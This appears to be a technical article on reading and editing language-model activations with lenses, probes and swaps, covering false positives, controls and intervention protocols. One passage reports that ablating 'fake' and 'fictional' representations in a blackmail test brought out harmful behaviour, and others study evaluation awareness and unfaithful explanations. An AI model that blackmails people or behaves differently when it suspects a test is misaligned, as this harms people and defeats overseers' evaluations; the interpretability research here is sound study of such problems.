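|---|---|---|---|
| One word, eleven positions | 275 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Thirty words, eleven positions | 275 | 1.6 | 81% |
| Thirty words, 1,000 positions | 25,000 | 149 | Practically 100% |

A list of thirty words is realistic for a vague suspicion such as deception, which could show up as "fake", "trick", "hidden", "secretly" or many other words. If the reader chooses the words only after seeing the readouts, the effective list is much longer.

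Real readouts from different layers are correlated, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. If the 25 layers came in five blocks with identical readouts, the expected number of hits in the second row would still be 1.6, but the chance of at least one would fall to 28%. Each false hit would then span five layers and look well supported. Gurnee and colleagues told their auditing agent to trust an idea more if it appeared in several layers or at several nearby positions. This is a reasonable way to screen out isolated noise, but agreement between neighbouring layers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readouts.

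The best way to avoid false positives is to decide where to look and what to look for before seeing the readings. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, reads every model at two-thirds of its depth (layer 40 of 60 in one model and layer 27 of 40 in another) and reports results for other layers separately. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a fixed list of words about falsity. It counts how many of a J-lens's top ten tokens are on the list, then averages the count over the whole response and over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B, so one striking word at one position hardly changes the result.

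The list has 15 English words, such as "untrue" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese ones, because the lens produces words in both languages on Qwen. The Chinese words came from the model's own reasoning, which is a sensible place to find the terms it uses. But a list taken from the responses it will score can reflect accidental features of those responses, so the words should come from separate responses.

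A fixed word list can still be a poor one. Donnelly and colleagues got very different results from the same J-lens with different word lists. On real chatbot conversations, the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap, so the difference is more than noise. Anyone who tries several lists should pick one using one set of prompts and report its results on a different set.

A score also needs a baseline from ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues' score for evaluation awareness was around 1.0 in real conversations, so a positive score alone is not a sign that the model suspects it is being evaluated. "Fictional", one of the two words behind the score, could also come up in a conversation about novels. Of sixteen evaluations, ten scored above ordinary conversations with Claude, and twelve scored above ordinary coding sessions.

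Control prompts can turn such a comparison into a significance test. Run exactly the same search, with the same words, layers and positions, on $N$ matched prompts that don't involve the concept. If $b$ of them produce at least as many hits as the real prompt, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{N+1}$$

For example, if 4 of 99 control prompts do as well as the real one, $p$ is 0.05. The control readouts have the same correlations between layers and the same uneven token frequencies as the real one, so the test doesn't require layers to be independent or tokens to be equally likely. It assumes that the real prompt would behave like the controls if the concept were absent, so it is less reliable when the controls are poorly matched to the real prompt.

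### Agreement between readers

When two methods give the same reading, how much the second confirms the first depends on whether they tend to make the same errors. If each has a 10% false positive rate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases where the concept is absent. If they always make the same errors, both will be wrong in 10% of those cases.

The three lenses share much of their calculation. Before normalisation, and leaving out constants that don't depend on the activation, their scores for token $v$ are:

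| Lens | Score |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | $w_v^\top h$ |
| Tuned lens | $w_v^\top A_\ell h$ |
| J-lens | $w_v^\top J_\ell h$ |

All three lenses use the same unembedding row $w_v$. If the row for "spider" closely resembles the row for "web", each lens may confuse the two. Since $J_\ell$ contains the identity matrix, the J-lens's score includes the logit lens's score as one of its terms. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the model's next token, so they are guaranteed to agree there.

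In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two lenses gave similar results when used to find answers that Minerva-7B, an open model, represents internally but suppresses in its output. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, the J-lens found such answers on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. The target token's rank differed between them in only 14 of 125 cases. The J-lens also found more answers at every other depth the study reports. But without knowing how often each lens finds an answer that isn't there, we cannot tell whether the four extra detections are successes or false positives.

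In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which transplants an activation into another prompt. They wanted to know when a model settles on an answer during its written reasoning. They split the reasoning into steps and counted the model as settled once the logit lens gave the right answer more than 30% probability. The comparison covered 8,864 steps from three models on seven benchmarks.

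| | Middle layers | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the logit lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, since it almost never finds an answer that Patchscopes misses. This fairly describes the disagreements, but the 75.6% agreement rate is weaker support than it sounds. A lens that never found the answer in the middle layers would produce the same column if Patchscopes found it 24.4% of the time. The two methods would then agree only on steps where both found nothing. This is plausible because the logit lens often misses content in middle layers. The share of steps where both methods found the answer would be much more informative.

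When only Patchscopes finds the answer, it is also unclear whether the logit lens missed it or the model used later layers to work it out from the transplanted activation. Li and colleagues also trained tuned lenses on 30 examples, and these agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four tests. This agreement is little evidence that the logit lens is right, because the two lenses share an unembedding and may both tend to find nothing.

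Agreement between less similar methods is stronger evidence. For example, Gurnee and colleagues' evaluation score agrees with natural language autoencoders. Nanda expects some correlation because both depend on the structure of the model's token embeddings, but still thinks each corroborates the other to some extent.

A linear probe doesn't use the unembedding, so it can catch errors that the lenses share. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property in the J-lens by several standard deviations. They then used a probe for the property itself, after removing the part of the probe that lens vectors could express. The instruction moved this probe by at most about one standard deviation, while text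 that really had the property moved it by three to six. "Python" in the readout was therefore a sign that the model was following the instruction, not that it had misclassified the code.

### When the right word is missing

These checks make false positives rarer, but a strict word list or threshold can also miss real content, especially concepts longer than one token. "Prompt injection" appears in the J-lens as two separate words, "blackmail" as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tested both lenses on 126 questions with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. The J-lens found far fewer of the longer concepts, and averaging the scores of their pieces didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. A word list for the J-lens should therefore include the first pieces of longer words, although "black" will also produce many false positives.

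Some layers are unreadable. Gurnee and colleagues measured the excess kurtosis of the J-lens's scores, which is near zero when the scores look like random noise and high when a few tokens stand out. The kurtosis stayed near zero through the first third of the layers. Anyone using a new model can measure it on ordinary text and leave out the layers where no tokens stand out.

An empty readout in those layers doesn't show that they hold no concepts. In an experiment that didn't use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the proportions. From about layer 38 of 100, it was nearly always close to one country or the other. This suggests that the model settles on an interpretation at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful. Even so, the earlier layers may represent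 the country in a form the lens can't read.

A model can also use a property whose name doesn't appear in the readout. In the experiment with imagined properties, real past-tense sentences moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens's list. The tuned lens can also skip an intermediate concept and show the answer instead. Even in layers that are usually readable, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found top tokens they couldn't make sense of. It is better to record such readouts as unexplained than to choose the most suggestive word.

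### A checklist

1. Run the lens on ordinary text. Leave out unreadable layers, and correct for tokens that rank high everywhere.
2. Search the whole prompt for the word and related words, including in prohibitions and tool outputs.
3. Fix the words, layers, positions and threshold before looking at the prompts under study.
4. Run the identical search on matched prompts that use the same words but don't call for the concept.
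5. Confirm the reading on prompts that played no part in choosing the search.
6. Compare it with a reader that doesn't share the unembedding, and count separately the cases where both find the concept and where neither does.
7. If the word is missing, look for pieces of it and try a probe before concluding that the concept is absent.

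## Testing a reading by changing the activation

A reading can pass every check so far and still describe something the model doesn't use on that prompt. If a model works out how many legs a web-spinning animal has by first representing "spider", then replacing that representation with one for another animal partway through the run should change the answer from 8 to that animal's number of legs. An intervention tests this prediction directly, although an edit can also produce the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

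### Four edits

Let $v$ be the direction to test, such as the lens vector for "spider", scaled to length 1. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - (v^\top h)\,v$$

Steering needs a choice of strength, while in ablation the activation itself determines the size of the edit.

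*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a swap that exchanges two concepts. The source vector $v_s$ and the target vector $v_t$ form the columns of a matrix $V$, and the edit is

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^\dagger = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$ gives the coefficients $c_s$ and $c_t$ that bring $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ closest to $h$. The function $\sigma$ swaps them, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. The part of $h$ perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

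Clamping sets the coefficients back to their values from an unmodified run, whose activation is $h_{\text{clean}}$:

$$h \leftarrow h + V\big(V^\dagger h_{\text{clean}} - V^\dagger h\big)$$

Here $V$ can have more than two columns. Clamping is useful for blocking one route through the model while testing another.

Experimenters usually swap at every token position and across a band of layers. If they repeated the plain formula at each layer, the second swap would reverse the first, because the residual stream carries the exchanged coefficients up to the next layer. Setting the coefficients at each layer to the exchanged values from the unmodified run avoids this. Gurnee and colleagues describe their swaps as clamped in this way.

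### A swap with numbers

Let the vector for "spider" be $v_s = (1, 0)$ and the vector for "ant" be $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$. Suppose the activation contains a lot of "spider" and a little "ant":

$$h = 3v_s + 0.5v_t = (3.3,\ 0.4)$$

The inner product of $h$ with $v_t$ is $3.3\times0.6 + 0.4\times0.8 = 2.3$, although the coefficient of "ant" is only 0.5. The rest comes from "spider", because the two vectors overlap. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap and recovers the coefficients 3 and 0.5. Exchanging them gives

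$$0.5v_s + 3v_t = (2.3,\ 2.4)$$

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026), a paper on a viewer for reading and editing activations, uses a simpler swap based on inner products. The swap removes $(v_s^\top h)\,v_s$ and adds a multiple of $|v_s^\top h|$ along $v_t$. The table compares the edits with the multiplier set to 1.

| Edit | Result | "Spider" coefficient | "Ant" coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
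| None | (3.3, 0.4) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ablation of "spider" | (0, 0.4) | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Swap with the pseudoinverse | (2.3, 2.4) | 0.5 | 3 |
| The same at $\alpha = 2$ | (1.3, 4.4) | −2 | 5.5 |
| Swap with inner products | (1.98, 3.04) | −0.3 | 3.8 |

The inner-product swap uses the full 3.3 as the amount of "spider", so it removes too much "spider" and adds too much "ant". Ablation leaves the "ant" coefficient at 0.5 but lowers the inner product with $v_t$ from 2.3 to 0.32, so "ant" would fall in a readout even though the edit removed none of it.

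### What swaps achieved

The change from 8 to 6 after swapping "spider" for "ant" is one case from a larger test. Gurnee and colleagues used 50 questions that each combine two facts, and replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. A trial succeeded if the answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction. This happened on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and with Opus 4.5. Merely damaging the activation would hardly ever produce the answer that fits a randomly chosen replacement.

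The swap can also change words that come before the concept. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the experimenters replaced "fight" with "light" in the activation, the line ended in "morning light" instead. The change from "coming" to "morning", which came before the rhyme, would be hard to explain if the edit had only made the model more likely to write "light".

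Another experiment applied one swap to several questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. The overall rate is a poor summary because, at normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number-word swaps in none. Swaps tended to fail when the original activation had little similarity to the concept's lens vector. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may store them in directions that don't match the lens vectors. The failed swaps can't distinguish these explanations.

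### Was the answer already in the vector?

The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", and the vector for "ant" might contain a little of "6". Swapping the two vectors would then also swap the answers, even if the model never used the animal.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. If swapping an intermediate concept, such as the animal, worked only because its representation also contained the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier, at the median. This is good evidence that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. The pattern doesn't hold for every model and set of questions, since swapping the answer always worked better in Nanda's replication on Qwen.

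### Which part of the concept matters

The J-space component of an activation accounts for little of its variance, so most of a concept's representation might lie outside it. To find out which part affects the answer, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged activations over prompts that implied the concept through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split each probe into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which explained 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped concepts along each part separately on 90 questions.

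| What the experimenters swapped | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space part of the probes | 61% |
| Remainder of the probes | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part clamped | 6% |

The remainder's 28% success rate could mean that a second pathway carries the concept, or that later layers detect the concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. Clamping the J-space blocks this rewriting and lowers the success rate to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect goes through the J-space. However, the clamp also keeps the original concept in place, which counteracts the remainder. Setting the J-space coefficients to zero would be a fairer test of the remainder's effect alone.

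A similar experiment asked the model to think of an item from a category and name it. With all edits rescaled to the same size, swapping along the J-space part of a concept put the replacement among the model's top five words on 59% of trials. Swapping along the remainder did so on 5%, and clamping reduced that rate to zero.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in a different setting. Exchanging the whole activation between two runs, over a band of layers, lowered an acceptance rate from 0.467 to 0. Exchanging only the J-space component left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467, whether it contained 5 lens vectors or 200, and exchanging everything except that component lowered it to 0. Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of one concept, while this experiment split the entire activation, so its remainder contained nearly everything that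 differed between the runs. It is unsurprising that the remainder had a large effect, and a clamp would show whether it did so by changing the J-space in later layers. The failure of the J-space swap is more informative because it shows that the 61% result doesn't extend to every decision.

### Choosing a direction to edit with

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses by ablating each one's direction for the intermediate concept in questions that combine two facts. Ablating the J-lens direction changed the model's output, measured by KL divergence, about twice as much as ablating the logit lens or tuned lens direction. This might only mean that the activation had a larger component along the J-lens direction. J-lens swaps also succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses' directions in all three Claude models. This is better evidence, because a bigger edit along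 the wrong direction would not produce the right new answer.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the logit and tuned lenses are mainly for decoding and of little use for interventions. Two other studies found the logit lens very effective, but they tested a different kind of edit. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models towards simple topics on open-ended prompts, and the logit lens generally steered better than sparse autoencoders, probes and the tuned lens. Zahedi and colleagues explain much of the disagreement with an experiment on Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers.

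The prompt contained five worked examples and then a question such as "France", which the model answered with "Paris". The first edit steered the activation at the answer position towards another answer, such as "Tokyo". The second edit swapped "France" for "Japan" at the position of "France" and left the model to work out the capital. The first two number columns show the layer from which the first edit succeeded on at least 90% of items. The other columns show success rates for the second edit.

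| Task | Steering, logit lens | Steering, J-lens | J-lens swap, best layer | Random edit of the same size | Copying the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Layer 7 | Layer 28 | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | Layer 6 | Layer 30 | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Antonyms | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | Layer 8 | Layer 27 | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The logit lens direction is best for making the model produce a word at the current position, because the residual stream carries it to the output almost unchanged. The J-lens direction is better for changing what later positions read. At the layers where J-lens swaps worked best, logit lens swaps succeeded only 2% of the time for countries and 16% for products. The two directions for the same word are nearly perpendicular at layer 8, where their cosine similarity is 0.06, but the similarity rises to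 0.79 by layer 33.

To test whether a model uses an intermediate concept, you need the second kind of edit, so the J-lens is usually the right choice. Steering a model into saying a word shows that the edit works, but not that the model was using the word's concept before the edit.

The last two rows show how a J-lens swap can miss content that matters. Copying the whole activation for the new word worked at least 80% of the time, so the activation contained the needed information. But at layer 4 the J-lens ranked the input word only about 200th at its own position, and words with more dictionary meanings ranked worse. Averaging over many texts preserves a name's consistent effects but can blur those of a word such as "flat", which has several meanings. It is therefore worth checking that the lens shows the original word where the edit is made before interpreting a failed swap.

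### An effect through an unused route

An edit can produce the predicted answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023 for subspace patching, which replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part of an activation from another prompt. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the route as a dormant parallel pathway.

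A simple example has two numbers per activation. The first is 1 for spiders and −1 for ants, but no later layer reads it. Later layers compute the answer from the second number, which is 0 for both animals. The activations are then $h = (1, 0)$ for "spider" and $h' = (-1, 0)$ for "ant". Patching along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v = (1,0) - (1,1) = (0,-1)$$

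The second number is now −1, so the answer changes. Patching either number alone doesn't change the answer, because no layer uses the first and the second is the same for both animals. Patching along the diagonal direction does, because it uses the difference between the animals in the first number to change the second.

Replacing the whole activation also does nothing in this example, which suggests a check. If editing one direction changes the answer more than replacing the whole activation does, the edit is probably creating the effect. Zahedi and colleagues' successful swaps pass this check. On a separate set of pairs, they had 79% as much effect as full replacement for countries and 62% for products.

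In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that sensible explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the original study trained and evaluated its directions. If they are right, meeting the definition is not enough to reject an explanation. Illusions are still a risk when someone chooses a direction because patching it gives the desired output. Lens vectors carry less of this risk because they come from unrelated text. But the J-lens selects directions that affect later activations, so it is unsurprising that editing them has some effect. The evidence is the specific answer the edit produces, such as 6 for an ant.

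### Later layers and other positions

An unchanged answer after an ablation is weak evidence that the model didn't need the concept, because later layers can compensate. McGrath and colleagues observed this compensation when they ablated attention layers.

The edit may also be made at too late a layer. In Zahedi and colleagues' experiment, copying the activation for Japan over the one for Russia changed the answer from "Moscow" to "Tokyo" up to layer 21 and had no effect from layer 22. By then, later positions had already received the information about the country. Someone who tested only layer 25 at the edited position might conclude that the model doesn't use the country.

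Ablating a lens vector removes only part of a concept, and stronger edits amplify the vector's errors. In the experiments on Qwen in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, ablating the Chinese phrases that appeared in the model's readouts of ambiguous sentences had little effect, but steering away from them made the model miss more puns and other wordplay. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," for example, the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs. For each prompt, the experimenters used the greatest steering strength at which the model stayed coherent. As Nanda acknowledges, it is hard to rule out that the steering simply damaged the model.

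Strong edits can also produce activations unlike any the model normally computes. In the worked example, doubling the swap gives "spider" a coefficient of −2, which might never occur in a real run. Bhalla and colleagues note this problem but argue that edits can still be justified, since layers communicate by adding vectors. They also found that interventions often made the text less coherent, and that prompting for the topic worked better. Small edits are less likely to produce unusual activations. The J-lens swaps in Gemma moved the activation by only 1 to 5% of its length, and when they failed, the model kept its original answer.

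Copying an activation from another prompt avoids unnatural vectors but can put a natural one in the wrong context. Eftekharizadeh's first transplant experiment produced an effect of about the expected size, but the two prompts turned out to have different lengths, so their token positions did not line up.

### Edits that only add or remove a word

Each lens vector corresponds to a word, so an edit may only change how likely the model is to say that word. Zahedi and colleagues found a clear case of this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". "Texas" appears in the J-lens readout at both "Dallas" and the final "is". Replacing it with "California" at "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento", and swaps of this kind produced the new capital 92% of the time across 40 pairs of US cities. The same edit at "is" makes the model answer "California". Swaps at that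 position produced the new capital on at most 8% of US pairs, so the readout there doesn't show where the model uses the state.

This problem affects the Minerva-7B study, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*. The researchers took 25 cases where the model had repeated a falsehood from its prompt although the right answer appeared in the readout. When they ablated the direction for the false word throughout generation, the model gave the right answer in 11 cases. Ablating a random direction, or the direction for an unrelated word or the right word, never had this effect. These controls show that the effect was specific to the false word's direction, but the edit may only have stopped the model from saying that word, leaving the right answer as the next most likely one. Banning the false word from the output, without changing any activation, would test this.

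Longer responses make the problem worse, because each word affects those that follow. In one test, Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an executive, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens readout. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating these representations could bring out harmful behaviour. Nanda points out that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing that the situation looked like a test, which could change what it did next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never blackmailed the executive, even when it didn't mention a test.

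Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues more convincingly rules out the explanation that the edit merely suppresses a word. They used 63 texts that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. Ablating the "France" vector in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as simple suppression would. Ablating it in earlier layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but when the model had to name a different country, it became about five times as likely to say "France", which suppressing the word could not have caused. Inhibiting a different country's vector by the same amount had a much smaller effect.

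### An average that looked like an effect

Averages over items can also mislead. If 19 of 20 prompts score 0 and the last scores 10, the mean is 0.5, which could look like a moderate effect throughout. An early rule Eftekharizadeh used to choose a layer for an intervention picked one because a single item dominated an unweighted mean. On items the method hadn't been fitted to, the score at that layer was only 0.004, on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction. The medians and individual results would have exposed the problem.

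### Directions that predict but do not steer

A direction can predict a model's behaviour even when steering along it doesn't change that behaviour. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. It sometimes ignored the error, sometimes corrected it openly and sometimes followed it to a wrong answer. A probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT correctly identified the behaviour 75% of the time. But across 11,556 generated texts, steering along single probe directions did not change the type of behaviour at any layer or strength tested.

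A combination of eight directions did better. It changed the behaviour in about 25% of the cases where the model had followed the error, but not in those where the model had ignored the error. The model had openly corrected the error in too few cases to judge the effect there.

Part of the explanation may be that the best direction for prediction is not the best one for steering. Suppose one entry of an activation contains the signal plus some noise, and a second entry contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first, which leaves the signal. But steering along that direction also lowers the second entry, even though its average is the same for both behaviours. Steering along the difference between the average activations for the two behaviours avoids this problem. Neither direction will work if the model computes the decision elsewhere.

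The Minerva study also used a probe that detected truth with 77% accuracy, but ablating the probe's direction restored none of the right answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* treats the contrast with the 11 successes as proof that what a probe can decode need not control the output. The principle is right, but the comparison is uneven because the successful edit removed the false answer, while this one removed a signal about truth. There is little reason to expect that removing such a signal would restore the right answers.

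### What counts as evidence of use

In September 2026, Eftekharizadeh proposed a stricter standard for interventions. The case study tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what actually caused that answer. The prompt is a multiple-choice question with a sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations rarely mentioned the cue.

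The standard requires a control for each kind of positive result. The control removes the variable's value, here which option the expert named, and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

| Positive result | Possible reason unrelated to the variable | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | They matter for almost any text | Equally important components of the same kind |
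| Transplanting an activation changes the output | Any foreign activation would | An activation from a run with a different cue |
| A direction predicts the cue | The model encodes the cue without using it | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels |

Only the effect beyond the control counts as evidence. If $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the real intervention and $\Delta(I_0)$ that of its control, the result is

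$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

Transplanting an activation from a run with the original cue moved the explanation's predictions by 0.194, and transplanting one from a run with another cue moved them by 0.189, so almost the entire effect came from the transplant itself, whichever cue the run had.

For directions, the effect is measured on a scale where 1 is the change from actually altering the cue. A model passes only if three conditions hold in the same analysis:

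- The 95% confidence interval for the real direction's effect excludes zero.
- The control reproduces less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for that ratio.
- The interval for the control's own effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10.

The most instructive failure was in Llama-3.2-3B, where a direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Erasing it had an effect of 0.0028, which was small but clearly above zero and larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with a similar spread. However, erasing a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. The two edits were similar in size, so a larger control edit doesn't explain this. A study that used only the random direction as a control would have reported a positive result.

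Llama-3.2-1B met all three conditions in a test that replaced the activation's component along the direction with its value under the other cue. But the real edits were about three times the size of the scrambled-label edits and twelve times the size of the random ones. Edits along two vectors of length 1 can differ greatly in size because an activation may have a much larger component along one than the other. The size of the real edits is therefore a plausible alternative explanation for the result.

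Under this standard, a failed test leaves the reading unestablished, but the variable might still affect the output through another direction, layer or position. In the case study, the edit changed only one position. The sentence with the cue stayed in the prompt, so information from it could still reach the explanation through attention. A near-zero effect is therefore compatible with heavy use of the cue.

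The limit of one half is a matter of judgement, and a scrambled-label direction is an imperfect control because scrambling also changes which options the fit compares. More importantly, Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules before looking at the test results. On the data used to finalise the design, erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the estimated effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

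### A protocol

1. Write down the exact prediction before the test, and include a replacement that should leave the answer unchanged. Replacing "spider" with "scorpion" should still give 8, because scorpions also have eight legs.
2. Choose the layers and positions on separate prompts. Copying the whole activation from a matched prompt of the same length shows where an edit can work and roughly how much it can achieve.
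3. Check that the lens shows the original concept where the edit will take place.
4. Swap the two concepts using the pseudoinverse, starting at normal strength. Record how far each edit moves the activation.
5. Repeat the test with edits of the same size along a random direction and along the lens vector of an unrelated word. For a probe, also fit a direction to scrambled labels.
6. Swap the answers directly and compare the layers at which each swap takes effect.
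7. If another part of the activation also has an effect, repeat that edit while clamping the first part.
8. Check whether the model gives the answer that follows from the new concept or just says the concept's name. For longer texts, compare the edit with a ban on the word in the output.
9. Run the final test once on new prompts, and report the results by item and category alongside the average.
10. If the effect doesn't exceed the controls, record the model's use of the concept as "not established" for that model, task, layer and position.

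## When what can be read and what the model uses differ

What can be read from a model's activations can differ from what the model uses. Researchers first studied this gap in linear probes, which ignore what an activation does later. The J-lens also has this gap, even though its readouts come from the model's own derivatives.

### Removing what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. They removed a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the property, deletes the direction the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. Removing the most readable properties generally did not do the most damage, so probe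 accuracy was not a reliable measure of how much the model used a property.

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on a more precise way to erase a concept, reports that 20 rounds of the removal method INLP deleted hundreds of dimensions, yet a classifier could still predict the concept better than chance. A drop in performance could therefore come from losing other information, and the absence of a drop could come from incomplete removal. LEACE instead changes the activations as little as possible while giving every label $z$ the same average activation, $\mathbb{E}[h \mid z] = \mathbb{E}[h]$. A linear classifier trained on the edited activations can then do no better than one that ignores them.

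With this cleaner method, erasing part of speech had only a mild effect on BERT up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, while linear probes read part of speech best in earlier layers. The early layers may still use grammar despite the mild effect, because later layers can recover a word's part of speech from the surrounding words. But someone who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have picked one where the erasure did little.

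*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) confirms that the original numbers should be treated with caution. In two of three cases, deleting random directions hurt the model more than INLP did, so INLP's damage there isn't evidence that the model needed the property. Random deletion never hurt the model more than LEACE or mean projection, which deletes the directions separating the labels' average activations. Models edited with either method also recovered better than those edited with INLP when the researchers explicitly gave them the missing label, as expected if the label was what they lacked.

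### Why an average effect can be absent from one prompt

A lens built from derivatives does measure effects, but not necessarily the effect in question. Before the final normalisation, the lens vector for "Spanish" is an average over many texts $x$ of the gradient of that word's score $s$. The effect of a small edit $\delta$ on the prompt at hand, $x_0$, depends on a different gradient, that of the margin $m$ between two possible answers:

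$$j_{\text{Spanish}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\nabla_h\, s_{\text{Spanish}}(x)\big], \qquad \Delta m(x_0) \approx \nabla_h\, m(x_0)^\top \delta$$

If the prompt is a question about which language a passage is in, the margin involves the word "Spanish" itself, and the two gradients should be similar. But if the task is to write the next sentence, the margin might compare "casa" with "maison", and a push that makes the model more likely to output "Spanish" need not affect that choice at all.

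Even for the same word, an average can hide large differences between texts. Yan and colleagues interpret the lens as an expectation over future readouts and describe its causal geometry as highly sparse. If a few strong effects dominate the average, a prompt with none of them may show little of the effect the lens predicts.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that the effect of a direction can depend greatly on where the model is in its answer. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. They then added the lens vector for a concept, such as "lightning", to its activations on the user's message. The model named the concept in most trials, but only at the point in its answer where it had to say what the thought was.

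The report also depended on a small group of attention heads that carry lens content between positions. Disabling the top 1% of these heads in the relevant layers cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. So the concept affected the answer only when it was needed to answer the question and the heads could carry it between positions.

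### The language of a passage and the length of a line

Gurnee and colleagues ran their experiment on the language of a passage with eight passages and four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" had these effects:

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to answer another question | García Márquez, "Hola", peseta | Victor Hugo, "Bonjour", franc |
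| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. The language's name was about equally readable in all four tasks, but the swap changed the answer in nearly every trial of the first two and had almost no effect in the other two.

The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still attend to the unchanged Spanish words in the passage when it wrote the next sentence. The experiment therefore shows that "Spanish" in the readout at the question doesn't control the continuation. It doesn't show whether the same direction matters inside the passage.

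Conversely, a model can use content that the lens doesn't show. Line length guided the model's line breaks without appearing in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on eleven passages by swapping the directions for all the numbers in the forties with those for the sixties, this time at every position. The swap did not move the line breaks when the model continued a passage. But it changed the answer from 46 to 65 when the model was asked how many characters a line had, and from F to S when it was asked for the first letter of that number. Number tokens appeared at more positions for the first-letter question than for the direct one, although the first-letter question didn't require the model to output a number.

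The lens can evidently show these numbers, so a limited vocabulary doesn't explain their absence during ordinary continuation. The model seems to convert the line length to a readable form only when a question requires it. An auditor who applied the lens only during the continuation would have missed a quantity that was guiding the output.

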